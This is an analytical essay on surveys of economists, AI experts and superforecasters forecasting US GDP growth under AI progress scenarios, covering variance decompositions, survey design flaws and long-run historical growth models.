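Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, for example because it is unclear whether it would include economic activity in space.

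Respondents also estimated a level that growth had only a 10 percent chance of falling below. Some of the lowest estimates came from people who expect the most from AI. One superforecaster entered minus 100 percent, meaning that the economy ceases to exist, because they saw a 40 percent chance that humanity dies out if AI reaches human level in every area. The same person's central forecast for growth to 2030 was 3.8 percent, well above the median. An economist with a central forecast of 3.5 percent also entered minus 100 percent for 2050.

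### A second panel in February 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. From this panel, 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists answered a shorter version of the five-group survey between February 9 and March 2, 2026.

| Median GDP growth, percent a year | Economists | AI experts | Computer scientists |
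|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, unconditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2045–2049, unconditional | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The results are much like those of the five-group survey. Economists and AI experts have identical unconditional medians, this time for the late 2040s as well, but their forecasts diverge when they assume rapid progress. Computer scientists are the most optimistic about the 2020s, with a median of 5 percent in the rapid scenario. For the late 2040s, a quarter of the AI experts again forecast very high growth in that scenario, 11 percent or more.

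This confirmation is useful because the panel includes more people who work on AI. Karger and colleagues report that 76 industry experts completed the panel's first three surveys, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some of these experts may have dropped out before February.

Economists on the panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent among economists in the five-group survey. For AI experts, the medians were 23 percent on the panel and 15 percent in the five-group survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations may have risen over the winter, but the two surveys questioned different samples, so the panel's members may have been more optimistic all along. Although the panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely, their growth forecast for the 2020s was the same, at 2.5 percent. Both surveys closed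 by early March 2026, so the answers do not reflect later developments in AI.

### Reasons to doubt the agreement

Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, counting anyone on both of their lists twice, and only 30 people completed the survey, compared with 38 of the 54 superforecasters they contacted. People who will spend eight hours on economic forecasts may know more about economics than their coworkers do, or have more patience for gradual change. The pay of $100 an hour was also probably more attractive to think-tank researchers than to engineers at leading AI companies.

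Nearly half of the AI experts (25 of 52) work on policy rather than building AI. Some may study AI progress closely enough to count as technologists, but others may know AI mainly through its regulation. The growth medians combine them with the company employees, so any difference between economists and people who build AI could be larger than it appears.

The economists were also younger and more often European than the full group on the invitation lists. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists, which lowered the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. They made no such correction for the AI experts, so the gap between the two groups widened from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

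The survey screen may also have distorted the forecasts, because it displayed a graph of past growth next to the question. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A graph showing growth of around 2 or 3 percent could have pulled both groups' forecasts toward that level, and so closer together. Karger and colleagues mention anchoring as one possible reason that their AI experts' forecasts are lower than those of prominent people in the industry. They also told respondents how another expert panel had judged the three scenarios, which may have narrowed the range of views about AI progress.

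Anchoring cannot have been overwhelming, since a quarter of the AI experts saw the same kind of graph and still forecast growth of at least 10 percent in one of the scenarios. It could have mattered more for the unconditional forecasts, which came with no description of an extraordinary world to weigh against the graph. Hiding the graph from a random half of respondents would have measured the effect. Without such a test, nobody can say whether the graph distorted people's views or only reminded them of a fact that any careful forecaster would look up.

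The choice of periods is a bigger problem than the graph. The period for growth "to 2030" ends at the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. In the rapid scenario, the most capable systems could therefore arrive after the period ends. Averaging over five years also hides late acceleration. Someone who expects growth of 2.4 percent a year through 2028 and then 15 percent in 2029 would report an average of only 4.8 percent.

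The second period begins in 2045, so respondents gave no forecast for the fifteen years before it. Many technologists expect the fastest growth in those years. Sholto Douglas's "economic doublings" would come in the 2030s, and most of the period covered by William MacAskill's bet with Benjamin Moll, which ends in 2033, also falls in the gap. One economist in the survey explained that growth in the late 2040s would be lower if firms had finished adopting AI by 2045 than if they were still adopting it. A technologist who expects a boom in the 2030s followed by a slowdown could therefore give unremarkable forecasts for both periods.

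The scenarios also don't cover AI after 2030. One economist, who forecast 4 percent growth to 2030, assumed that AI would reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario, only at different times. Under that assumption, the three forecasts for the late 2040s differ mainly in how long AI has been at that level, and even the "slow" forecast includes the effects of powerful AI.

Finally, people with the most extreme expectations may be missing or hard to identify. Someone who expects AI in 2030 to go far beyond the rapid scenario could only choose that scenario. Karger and colleagues also treated growth above 30 percent as a possible typing error and asked experts who entered such a figure to check it. Those experts would have included anyone who meant to predict explosive growth. They could keep their answers, and the medians changed only slightly after this review and the removal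 of contradictory forecasts.

### How spokespeople can exaggerate a disagreement

Two professions can seem to disagree more than they do if the best-known people in each hold unusual views. In the survey, the median unconditional growth forecasts of economists and AI experts for the late 2040s differ by half a percentage point. But an economist in the lowest quarter of economists' forecasts expects growth of 2 percent or less, and an AI expert in the highest quarter of AI experts' forecasts expects 5.5 percent or more, so they disagree by at least 3.5 points. Under rapid progress, the same comparison gives a gap of at least 7 points, about four times the difference between the medians in that scenario.

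In the rapid scenario, a quarter of economists forecast 4.5 percent or more, and a quarter of AI experts forecast 3.1 percent or less. An organizer could also make economists look like the optimists by choosing one debater from each of these groups. A debate between Korinek and Karpathy might have the same effect.

This can happen without anyone choosing speakers dishonestly. A forecast of 15 percent growth makes for a more interesting podcast than a forecast of 3 percent, and the head of an AI company has investors and recruits to persuade. News coverage can have a similar effect even when it is accurate. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, a short item about the five-group survey, told readers that growth could reach levels not seen since World War II "under the fastest scenarios". The item left out the 2.5 percent growth that respondents expected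 and the low probability they gave to the rapid scenario.

Economists' best-known forecast, Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, is also unrepresentative. The surveyed economists' median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2020s is 1.2 percent, or 1.0 percent if AI progress is slow. For the late 2040s, the medians are 1.5 and 1.1 percent. These medians suggest that the typical economist in the survey expects AI to add at least 0.2 to 0.4 points, three to six times Acemoglu's figure.

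The choice of spokespeople explains less on the technologists' side, because Amodei's forecast is far outside the usual range even for AI experts. The median AI expert gave growth only a 10 percent chance of exceeding 6.5 percent in 2025–2029, assuming rapid AI progress. Either the heads of AI companies expect much faster growth than most of their employees do, or the employees who agree with them did not take the survey. The February panel makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, since it reached more people in the industry and produced similar medians. But its members answered the same questions about the same two periods, so technologists who expect the boom to come in the 2030s could not say so in either survey.

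## Do the groups disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists might forecast slower growth than technologists because they doubt that AI will become very capable, or because they doubt that very capable AI would speed up growth much. Cunningham favors the first explanation, but Karger and colleagues, who designed their survey partly to test his claim, favor the second.

### The odds of rapid progress

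On average, economists and AI experts in the five-group survey gave rapid AI progress nearly the same odds, so doubts about AI don't explain why economists forecast less growth.

| Average probability for the end of 2030, percent | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| AI experts | 38.1 | 45.9 | 16.1 |
| Superforecasters | 45.0 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| Public | 40.8 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

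Economists and AI experts differ by at most 2.1 percentage points in the probability they assign to any scenario. The public assigns rapid progress a higher probability than any other group, including the AI experts.

Members of each group disagree widely. A quarter of the economists put the probability of the slow scenario at 17 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. The AI experts' answers were just as spread out. Two economists chosen at random will usually disagree about AI far more than the average economist disagrees with the average AI expert.

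Respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose at the end of 2030 as the best match for the world. They first saw earlier expert forecasts that about 22 percent of such a panel would choose the rapid scenario. Seeing those forecasts could have drawn the groups together, but both groups' averages were well below 22 percent, so respondents did not simply copy the number.

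### Separating the two kinds of disagreement

Individuals' growth forecasts could still differ because they disagree so much about AI. Karger and colleagues check this with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by taking their average squared distance from the mean. The decomposition splits the variance of growth forecasts into parts with different causes.

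Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent a year if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Both are unsure of their growth forecasts, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

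The average chance of rapid progress is 25 percent. Average growth under rapid progress is 7.6 percent, which is closer to A's 8 than to B's 6 because A thinks the scenario four times as likely and so counts for four times as much. Average growth without rapid progress is 2.24 percent. The two averages are 5.36 points apart, which is 28.7 when squared. The total variance is 6.05, and it has four parts:

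| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.165 × 28.7 | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress | 0.0225 × 28.7 | 0.65 | 11% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3% |

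The 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, the variances of a yes-or-no event under each forecaster's probability. The 0.0225 is the variance of the two probabilities, because 40 and 10 percent are each 15 percentage points from their average and 0.15² is 0.0225. The 0.64 and 0.038 are the variances of the two growth forecasts within each scenario.

Only the two rows on disagreement matter here, because the other uncertainty would remain even if A and B agreed about everything. Disagreement about the odds accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about growth for 3 percent, so A and B disagree mainly about AI. Their overall forecasts, 4.4 percent for A and about 2.8 percent for B, support the same conclusion. If B accepted A's odds and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

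### What the survey found

The real forecasts look nothing like the example.

| Share of variance in GDP growth forecasts, percent | Economists, 2025–2029 | AI experts, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 | 79.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1 | 14.3 | 19.4 | 31.1 |
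| Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In economists' forecasts to 2030, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about how likely each scenario is. In terms of growth rates, the standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points for the first and less than 0.1 for the second. But most of the variance, about 84 percent, comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement between economists.

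A simpler comparison supports this. Karger and colleagues split the economists at the median of the odds they gave to rapid AI progress. The half that gave higher odds forecast only slightly faster growth than the other half, and the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily.

### Why the odds matter so little

The variance that comes from disagreement about the odds is a product of two numbers:

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)\times(\mu_R-\mu_N)^2$$

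Here $p_i$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to rapid progress, $\mu_R$ is average growth under rapid progress, and $\mu_N$ is average growth without it. If forecasters expect similar growth either way, $\mu_R - \mu_N$ is close to zero, and disagreement about the odds of rapid progress adds little to the gap between their growth forecasts.

The survey's published shares imply that economists' average growth forecasts for 2025–2029 with and without rapid AI progress are only about 1 percentage point apart, so disagreement about the odds of rapid progress has little effect on their overall forecasts. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, roughly the 25th and 75th percentiles of economists' answers. If rapid progress adds 1 point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 points. If rapid progress instead meant 30 percent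 growth, the same difference in odds would put their forecasts more than 3.5 points apart.

The disagreements about AI and about the economy would matter equally if economists expected rapid AI progress to add about 7 points to growth, with everything else held fixed. Amodei expects more than that, so among people who share his view of what powerful AI would do, a dispute about growth could easily be a dispute about AI.

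Economists disagree a good deal about AI, but most of them expect growth to be similar whichever view is right. The 0.3 percent share is therefore not evidence that they agree about AI. It is small partly because the scenarios and the first growth period cover different dates, but it is just as small for the late 2040s.

Some choices in the calculation also keep the share low. Karger and colleagues cap growth forecasts at 10 percent so that a few extreme ones do not dominate the variance. A forecast of 30 percent therefore counts as 10, which matters little for most economists but more for the AI experts with very high forecasts. They also drop people whose answers contradict each other, such as those who assign high odds to rapid progress but give a narrow overall range for growth. This removed 7 percent of economists' forecasts to 2030 and 22 percent of AI experts'.

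The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for their unconditional forecasts and for the rapid scenario. Economists disagree most about whether progress will be slow or moderate, and merging the two counts this as disagreement about economics. Correcting for it would probably not reverse the result. Economists' median forecasts to 2030 for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so even the wide spread in the odds they assign to them accounts for roughly 1 to 2 percent of the total variance. If that amount were counted as disagreement about AI progress instead, disagreement about economics would still be several times as large.

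The 16.1 percent of the variance isn't all disagreement about AI either. About two-thirds of it comes from the merged slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who expects trade wars and low immigration will forecast slower growth in every scenario, and the decomposition counts this as disagreement about growth within a scenario even if that economist's views on AI are typical. Karger and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they describe this part of the variance as disagreement about AI's impact. Still, economists do disagree about something specific to very capable AI, because their growth forecasts are much further apart under rapid progress, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 points otherwise.

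### Comparing economists with AI experts

The decomposition explains why members of the same group give different forecasts. Combining each group's growth forecasts with the other group's odds can show why economists as a group forecast slower growth than AI experts.

For 2045–2049, economists' median growth forecasts are 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.8 percent under moderate progress and 3.5 percent under rapid progress. AI experts' medians are 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent. Weighting each number by the average probability of its scenario gives an overall figure for each group. For economists, it is

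$$0.386\times 2.0+0.474\times 2.8+0.140\times 3.5\approx 2.59$$

The table shows all four combinations.

| Growth in 2045–2049, percent a year | With economists' odds | With AI experts' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' growth forecasts | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| AI experts' growth forecasts | 3.64 | 3.68 |

The groups' overall growth forecasts differ by 1.09 points. Swapping only the odds they give each scenario changes the overall forecast by 0.02 to 0.04 points, while swapping only the growth they expect in each scenario changes it by more than a full point. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from differences in the growth they expect in each scenario.

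This calculation is an illustration, because it multiplies median growth forecasts by mean probabilities, and the result need not match anyone's actual forecast. The AI experts' unconditional median for the late 2040s is 3.0 percent, well below the calculated 3.68 percent. But the groups' probabilities are so similar that, under any reasonable way of combining the numbers, differences in them would explain only a small part of the gap between the groups' growth forecasts.

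The result from the February 2026 panel is similar but less extreme. When the panel's median odds are scaled to add up to 100 percent, the gap is about 0.6 points, and swapping the groups' odds changes the result by 0.07 to 0.12 points.

The two surveys differ on where the gap arises. In the five-group survey, about half of it comes from the moderate scenario, which both groups consider the most likely. On the February panel, the median forecasts of economists and AI experts are the same under slow progress, 0.1 points apart under moderate progress, and 2 points apart under rapid progress. The panel's result is somewhat more credible because the panel has more AI experts, and it suggests that the groups disagree only about very powerful AI.

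### What the scenarios leave open

These calculations count all disagreement within a scenario as disagreement about the economy. That is reasonable only if people considering the same scenario imagine the same AI. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the second growth period starts more than 14 years later, so people could imagine the same AI in 2030 and still expect different AI in that period.

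Two forecasters could agree completely about economics, both expecting growth of 3 percent a year until AI can do all human work and 10 percent after that. They could also give the three scenarios the same odds. If one thinks AI will be able to do all human work by 2045 in every scenario, and the other thinks it will not in any, their forecasts for the late 2040s will be 10 percent and 3 percent. They disagree only about AI, yet the decomposition would attribute the whole difference to growth within a scenario.

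At least one respondent thought much like the first of these forecasters. Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who took the survey, reports their answers in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In February the blogger gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and moderate progress 48 percent, and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. The choice between the two scenarios hardly affected the growth forecast, because the blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s in either case, with slower progress before 2030 delaying this by only a couple of years.

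The survey's forecasts suggest that others reasoned similarly. Even in the slow scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 2.6 percent for the late 2020s, and a quarter forecast at least 4.3 percent for the late 2040s. For economists, the same cutoff rose only from 2.2 to 2.5 percent. Wider use of the modest AI in that scenario could explain some of the AI experts' increase, but it seems more likely that these experts expect AI to keep improving after 2030.

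Repeating the calculation between the groups for 2025–2029 gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The gap in those years is about 0.4 points, again almost entirely from the growth forecasts. It widens to 1.09 points in the late 2040s, so most of it appears only after the scenarios stop specifying what AI can do. The widening could come from different beliefs about AI in the 2030s and 2040s, or from different beliefs about the economy, since AI's effects take time to build up. The survey had no question about how capable AI would be in 2045, so its answers can't show which explanation is right.

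Even for 2030, respondents may interpret the same scenario differently. Each scenario combines software with robotics, so someone who expects very capable software but much less capable robots has to choose the scenario that fits best overall. If they choose the rapid scenario, they may be imagining far fewer robots than someone else who chose it. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that barely meets its description while another imagines AI that far exceeds it.

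Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and agree that they would weaken the case against Cunningham. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This is somewhat reassuring, but those respondents may still have disagreed about how long robots would lag. Whether robots arrive two years or twenty years after capable software could make a large difference to growth in the 2040s.

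Bayesian Investor, a critic of the survey, doubts that differences in how people pictured 2030 explain much of the gap between forecasts, and finds it plausible that forecasts to 2030 differ mostly because people disagree about how fast AI will spread. This largely matches the survey's conclusion about the near term.

More broadly, the blogger argues that capabilities and diffusion become hard to separate over ten years or more. If AI could run new companies almost by itself, those companies could replace existing firms without waiting for them to reorganize. Someone who forecasts slow diffusion in the 2040s may therefore be assuming that AI will not be good enough to run a company.

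Part of the dispute is still about the economy. The blogger also argues that AI able to do human work would act like a rapid increase in population, and so would keep growth high even after firms finished adopting it. An economist in the survey expected growth to fall once adoption was complete. Two people could disagree about this even if they agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2045.

### How both conclusions can be right

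Most of the published papers that Cunningham compared assume what AI can do before they model its economic effects. The Goldman Sachs forecast counted only work up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty and left out outdoor and physical jobs. Baily's team assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent figure assumes AI that can do every task. Such different starting points would lead to different growth forecasts even if the papers shared every economic assumption. Cunningham is therefore mostly right about the published forecasts, although some of their inputs contain economic assumptions.

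Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth under the same descriptions of AI and found that the forecasts still differed. Their conclusion holds up well against the objections for growth to 2030. For the late 2040s, it is well supported only as a claim about the odds of the three scenarios, and economists and AI experts could still have very different expectations for AI after 2030.

Each side might also sincerely describe the dispute differently, because changing the odds of rapid AI progress affects their forecasts by different amounts. An economist with the survey's average odds and median growth forecasts for the late 2040s would forecast growth of about 2.6 percent overall. Suppose a technologist gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance, and expects 15 percent growth if it happens and 3 percent if it does not, for an overall forecast of 9 percent. Adopting the technologist's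 odds would raise the economist's forecast only to about 3 percent, while adopting the economist's odds would cut the technologist's forecast by nearly half, to 4.7 percent. To the technologist, the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but conceding that point would change the economist's forecast only slightly.

A better test would be to ask economists and technologists when AI will first be able to do nearly all human work, and how fast the economy would grow in the five years after that, whenever it happens. If the two groups differed only on the date, they would be disagreeing about AI, whereas if they differed only on growth, they would be disagreeing about the economy.

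## Historical growth data and the two-percent expectation

US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, and economists who expect AI to have little effect on growth usually start from that fact. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2023) plots the data on a scale where steady growth makes a straight line, and a 2 percent line fits closely for 150 years. Growth at that rate makes people about 20 times as rich over 150 years.

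Americans adopted electricity, cars, computers and the internet during those years. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy argues that someone who saw only the growth chart would struggle to find any of these technologies in it. Clancy expects growth to pick up once AI can do most or all human work, but gives only a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will reach ten times its usual rate for a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65 percent.

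The historical 2 percent trend is for GDP per person, while most AI forecasts are for total GDP, which also rises with population. If the US population grows by half a percent a year, the typical official forecast of 2.0 percent growth in total GDP implies 1.5 percent per person. Official forecasters therefore expect growth per person to be slower than its historical trend.

A straight line over 150 years can hide a slowdown of that size. Twenty years of growth at 1.5 percent instead of 2 would leave incomes about 9 percent below the line, a gap equal to about 3 percent of the chart's height. According to Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), Paul Krugman announced in 1990 that the era of 2 percent growth was over because output per worker had grown only 1 percent a year since 1973. The line on Jones's chart still fits in 2022, but he also finds that TFP growth in private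 business fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent afterward.

We can't use the historical record to determine whether AI will add 0.1 or 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, because a change that small could go unnoticed for decades. The record is more relevant to forecasts like Amodei's of 10 to 20 percent, since growth that fast would be obvious in the data within a few years.

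### Why new technologies may not have raised growth

In Jones's theory, incomes depend on the total number of ideas people have discovered, because any number of people can use an idea at once. But ideas are getting harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Constant growth therefore requires an ever larger research effort, so Jones doesn't treat 2 percent growth as inevitable.

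He divides the 2 points of yearly US growth since the 1950s among five sources:

| Source of growth per person | Points a year |
|---|---|
| A growing share of effort going into research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Less misallocation of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which supplies more researchers | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, but even it may stop, because birth rates in rich countries are already too low to maintain their populations. Jones's theory implies that growth will eventually slow to 0.3 percent or less unless new sources of growth emerge.

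On this view, major new technologies arriving every few decades may have kept growth at 2 percent, and AI may only postpone a slowdown. Clancy sketches how automation could keep growth steady. If machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, the people they free can help with the remaining tasks. If those tasks also need 1 percent more work each year because ideas are getting harder to find, the two changes cancel out and growth stays the same.

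If growth per person would otherwise fall to 1 percent, AI would have to add one percentage point to keep it at 2 percent. Most economists' published estimates of AI's effect are smaller than that.

Liu and McKibbin (2025) reviewed long-term projections and found general agreement that growth in world output per person will continue to slow, because of aging populations, weaker investment, slower technological progress and stagnating education. But such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, looked at projections to 2100 and found that most of them assume technology will improve at a constant rate, so they can't be used to test whether AI will change that rate.

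### What growth economists forecast before the AI boom

In a talk at Stanford in October 2025, Besiroglu cited a survey in which leading growth economists overwhelmingly expected growth of about 2 percent a year over the coming century. Most of their 90 percent ranges ran from 1 to 4 percent, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, which does not name the survey. It could be either the survey that Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published in 2018 or the one that the research institute Resources for the Future ran in 2019 and 2020. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) presents early results from the first, and *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) reports the second.

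| | Besiroglu's description | Christensen | Rennert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Include Angus Deaton, Charles Jones and Robert Gordon | 11 by July 2015 | 10, including Jones and Gordon |
| Area | World | World and major regions | OECD, mostly rich countries |
| Period | The coming century | 2010–2100 | 2020 to 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 |
| Range requested | 90 percent | 80 percent | 90 and 98 percent |

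The Resources for the Future survey is the better match, because its panelists were asked for 90 percent ranges and included two of the three economists. It is still imperfect, because Deaton was not on the panel and the questions were about the OECD. Rennert and colleagues also list Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson, who hosted Besiroglu's talk, among the participants.

Resources for the Future wanted the forecasts to help estimate the cost of carbon emissions, which depends on how rich people will be in future centuries. It interviewed each economist by video for about two hours. Nine of the ten first gave ranges for 11 questions with known answers, so that Rennert and colleagues could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. Six of the nine met a standard statistical threshold that about three-quarters of experts in similar studies miss. The economists then gave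 a median and ranges for output per person in each target year.

Most of them expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. They considered average long-run growth above 4 percent highly unlikely, and most often named rapid technological progress as what could cause it.

These answers leave little room for an AI boom. If output per person grew 20 percent a year for a single decade before 2100 and 2 percent a year the rest of the time, the average for 2020–2100 would be 4.1 percent, just above the top of most of the ranges Besiroglu described. Five years of 10 percent growth would fit easily within those ranges, because the average would be only 2.5 percent.

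But the economists gave these forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and doing well on a test of ordinary economic quantities is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting something unprecedented. Some of them have since published very different estimates for AI. Acemoglu's is 0.07 percentage points a year, while the paper Brynjolfsson co-wrote estimates 2.8. Adding 2.8 points to 2 percent growth would exceed the 4 percent that the panel thought so unlikely.

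Rennert and colleagues also combined the survey with a statistical model and trimmed the model's most extreme projections, partly because no country has sustained growth above 3 percent for a century. That may be sensible when estimating climate damage, but citing the resulting projections as evidence against explosive growth would be circular, because the highest ones were removed partly on the basis of past growth.

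The Christensen survey produced similar numbers, but the economists disagreed widely. The 11 economists' average forecasts for world growth per person ranged from 0.6 to 4.3 percent, and the combined forecast was 2.3 percent. Davidson notes that respondents rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. They saw growth data for 1900–2000 but nothing about earlier centuries or advanced AI. Nobody asked them about outcomes they thought less than 10 percent likely, so an economist who gave explosive growth an 8 percent chance could have given the same answers as one who thought it impossible.

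Short polls have similar limits. The Kent Clark Center's *Innovation and Growth* asked leading economists whether future innovations would be too weak to sustain the growth rates of the past 150 years for another century. Acemoglu disagreed with a confidence of 10 out of 10, but commented that the right answer was "uncertain". In the center's poll on AI's effect on growth over ten years, the Nobel laureate Eric Maskin voted "uncertain" but wrote that AI would most likely raise growth rates very substantially in the end, doubting only that it would happen within the decade.

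### The case for a longer record

Two percent annual growth is a recent development. The economist Benjamin Jones estimates that Americans' average income is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive. If income had always grown 2 percent a year, it would have been about five times that minimum 150 years ago, and would have equaled the minimum about 80 years before that. Growth must therefore have been much slower before about 1790, or people would have starved. Lant Pritchett, another member of the Resources for the Future panel, made this argument in 1997. It doesn't depend on estimates of ancient GDP.

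According to the estimates in Davidson's report, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Someone who extends this pattern will expect 30 percent annual growth within decades.

The researcher David Roodman fitted a model to these data in 2020. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. In models of this kind, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

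$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}=aY^{b}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $t$ is time, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If $b$ were zero, growth would stay at the constant rate $a$. When $b$ is positive, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the doublings take 35, 17.5, 8.75 years and so on. These times add up to 70 years, so output in the model becomes infinite after 70 years. Real output cannot become infinite, and Davidson argues only that such a model may be informative before the economy approaches physical limits.

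The usual explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop between population and ideas. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools can produce twice as much by copying what existing workers do. They also have more ideas, which everyone can use, so output more than doubles. When food is scarce, higher output lets more children survive, and they grow up to have more ideas.

Michael Kremer tested this theory in 1993 with five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. According to Davidson, their order by technology in 1500 matched their order by population at the start. The two orders would match by chance only once in 120 times. But any other factor that ranks the regions in the same order would explain the result equally well. Eurasia, for instance, may have had better plants and animals to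 domesticate than Australia.

The feedback loop between output and population ended around 1880, when families in industrializing countries began having fewer children even as they grew richer. Additional output then raised incomes instead of population. This would explain why growth stopped accelerating and settled at a steady rate. Besiroglu adds that biological limits on reproduction would have constrained growth in any case.

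AI could restore the loop if it could do any job a person can do. An economy could then use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and still more output. Electricity and computers could not do this because they replaced people only in some tasks.

Davidson expects growth to slow if such AI does not arrive. He puts the chance that it arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century above 30 percent, and the chance that it then causes such growth above one-third. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of at least 10 percent, although he puts it at about 30 percent in an appendix to the same report.

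This argument for explosive growth comes largely from economists. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for his theory of ideas, and Kremer is also a laureate. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) uses the same starting point to explain recent growth of 2 percent. Technologists who cite the argument are more confident than most economists that AI will meet its main condition.

### Doubts about the acceleration

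Nobody measured GDP before modern times, so economic historians infer it from scattered evidence. Davidson calls the ancient figures highly uncertain and accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BCE and 1500. If so, the smooth curve that Roodman's model extends may be partly an artifact of the estimates.

Most research on very long-run growth instead describes one big change around the industrial revolution, when growth rose from close to zero over a century or more and then leveled off. Roodman's own results give this some support, because growth rose faster at that time than his model predicted. Adding the invention of farming makes two jumps in about 10,000 years. If growth comes in jumps at that rate, the chance of another in any given century is about 2 percent, whereas the smooth curve implies that one is almost certain within decades.

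The 2 percent estimate is crude, because two events are too few to establish a rate. It also depends on jumps coming at random, but a general replacement for human labor would be a specific reason to expect one. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that growth jumped in the past but rules out another jump has to explain why the jumps would stop.

Recent data are a bigger problem for the smooth curve. Models like Roodman's imply that world growth should already be about 7 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson attributes this to their assumption that population still rises with output, which stopped being true around 1880. He also built a version that starts from actual recent growth, and it predicts explosive growth about 40 years later. Even someone who accepts the acceleration therefore has little reason to expect explosive growth in the 2030s or 2040s from the historical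 data alone, and would need evidence about AI to forecast it.

Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth with Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report. He agreed that growth had accelerated enormously but thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. His main historical objection was to measuring the past increase as a multiple. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, which makes another tenfold rise to 30 percent look like a repeat. But if growth was 0.03 percent for much of history, the increase was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would allow 300 percent. In percentage points, the past increase is about 3 with either starting figure, and growth has never risen by anything close to the 27 points needed to reach 30 percent.

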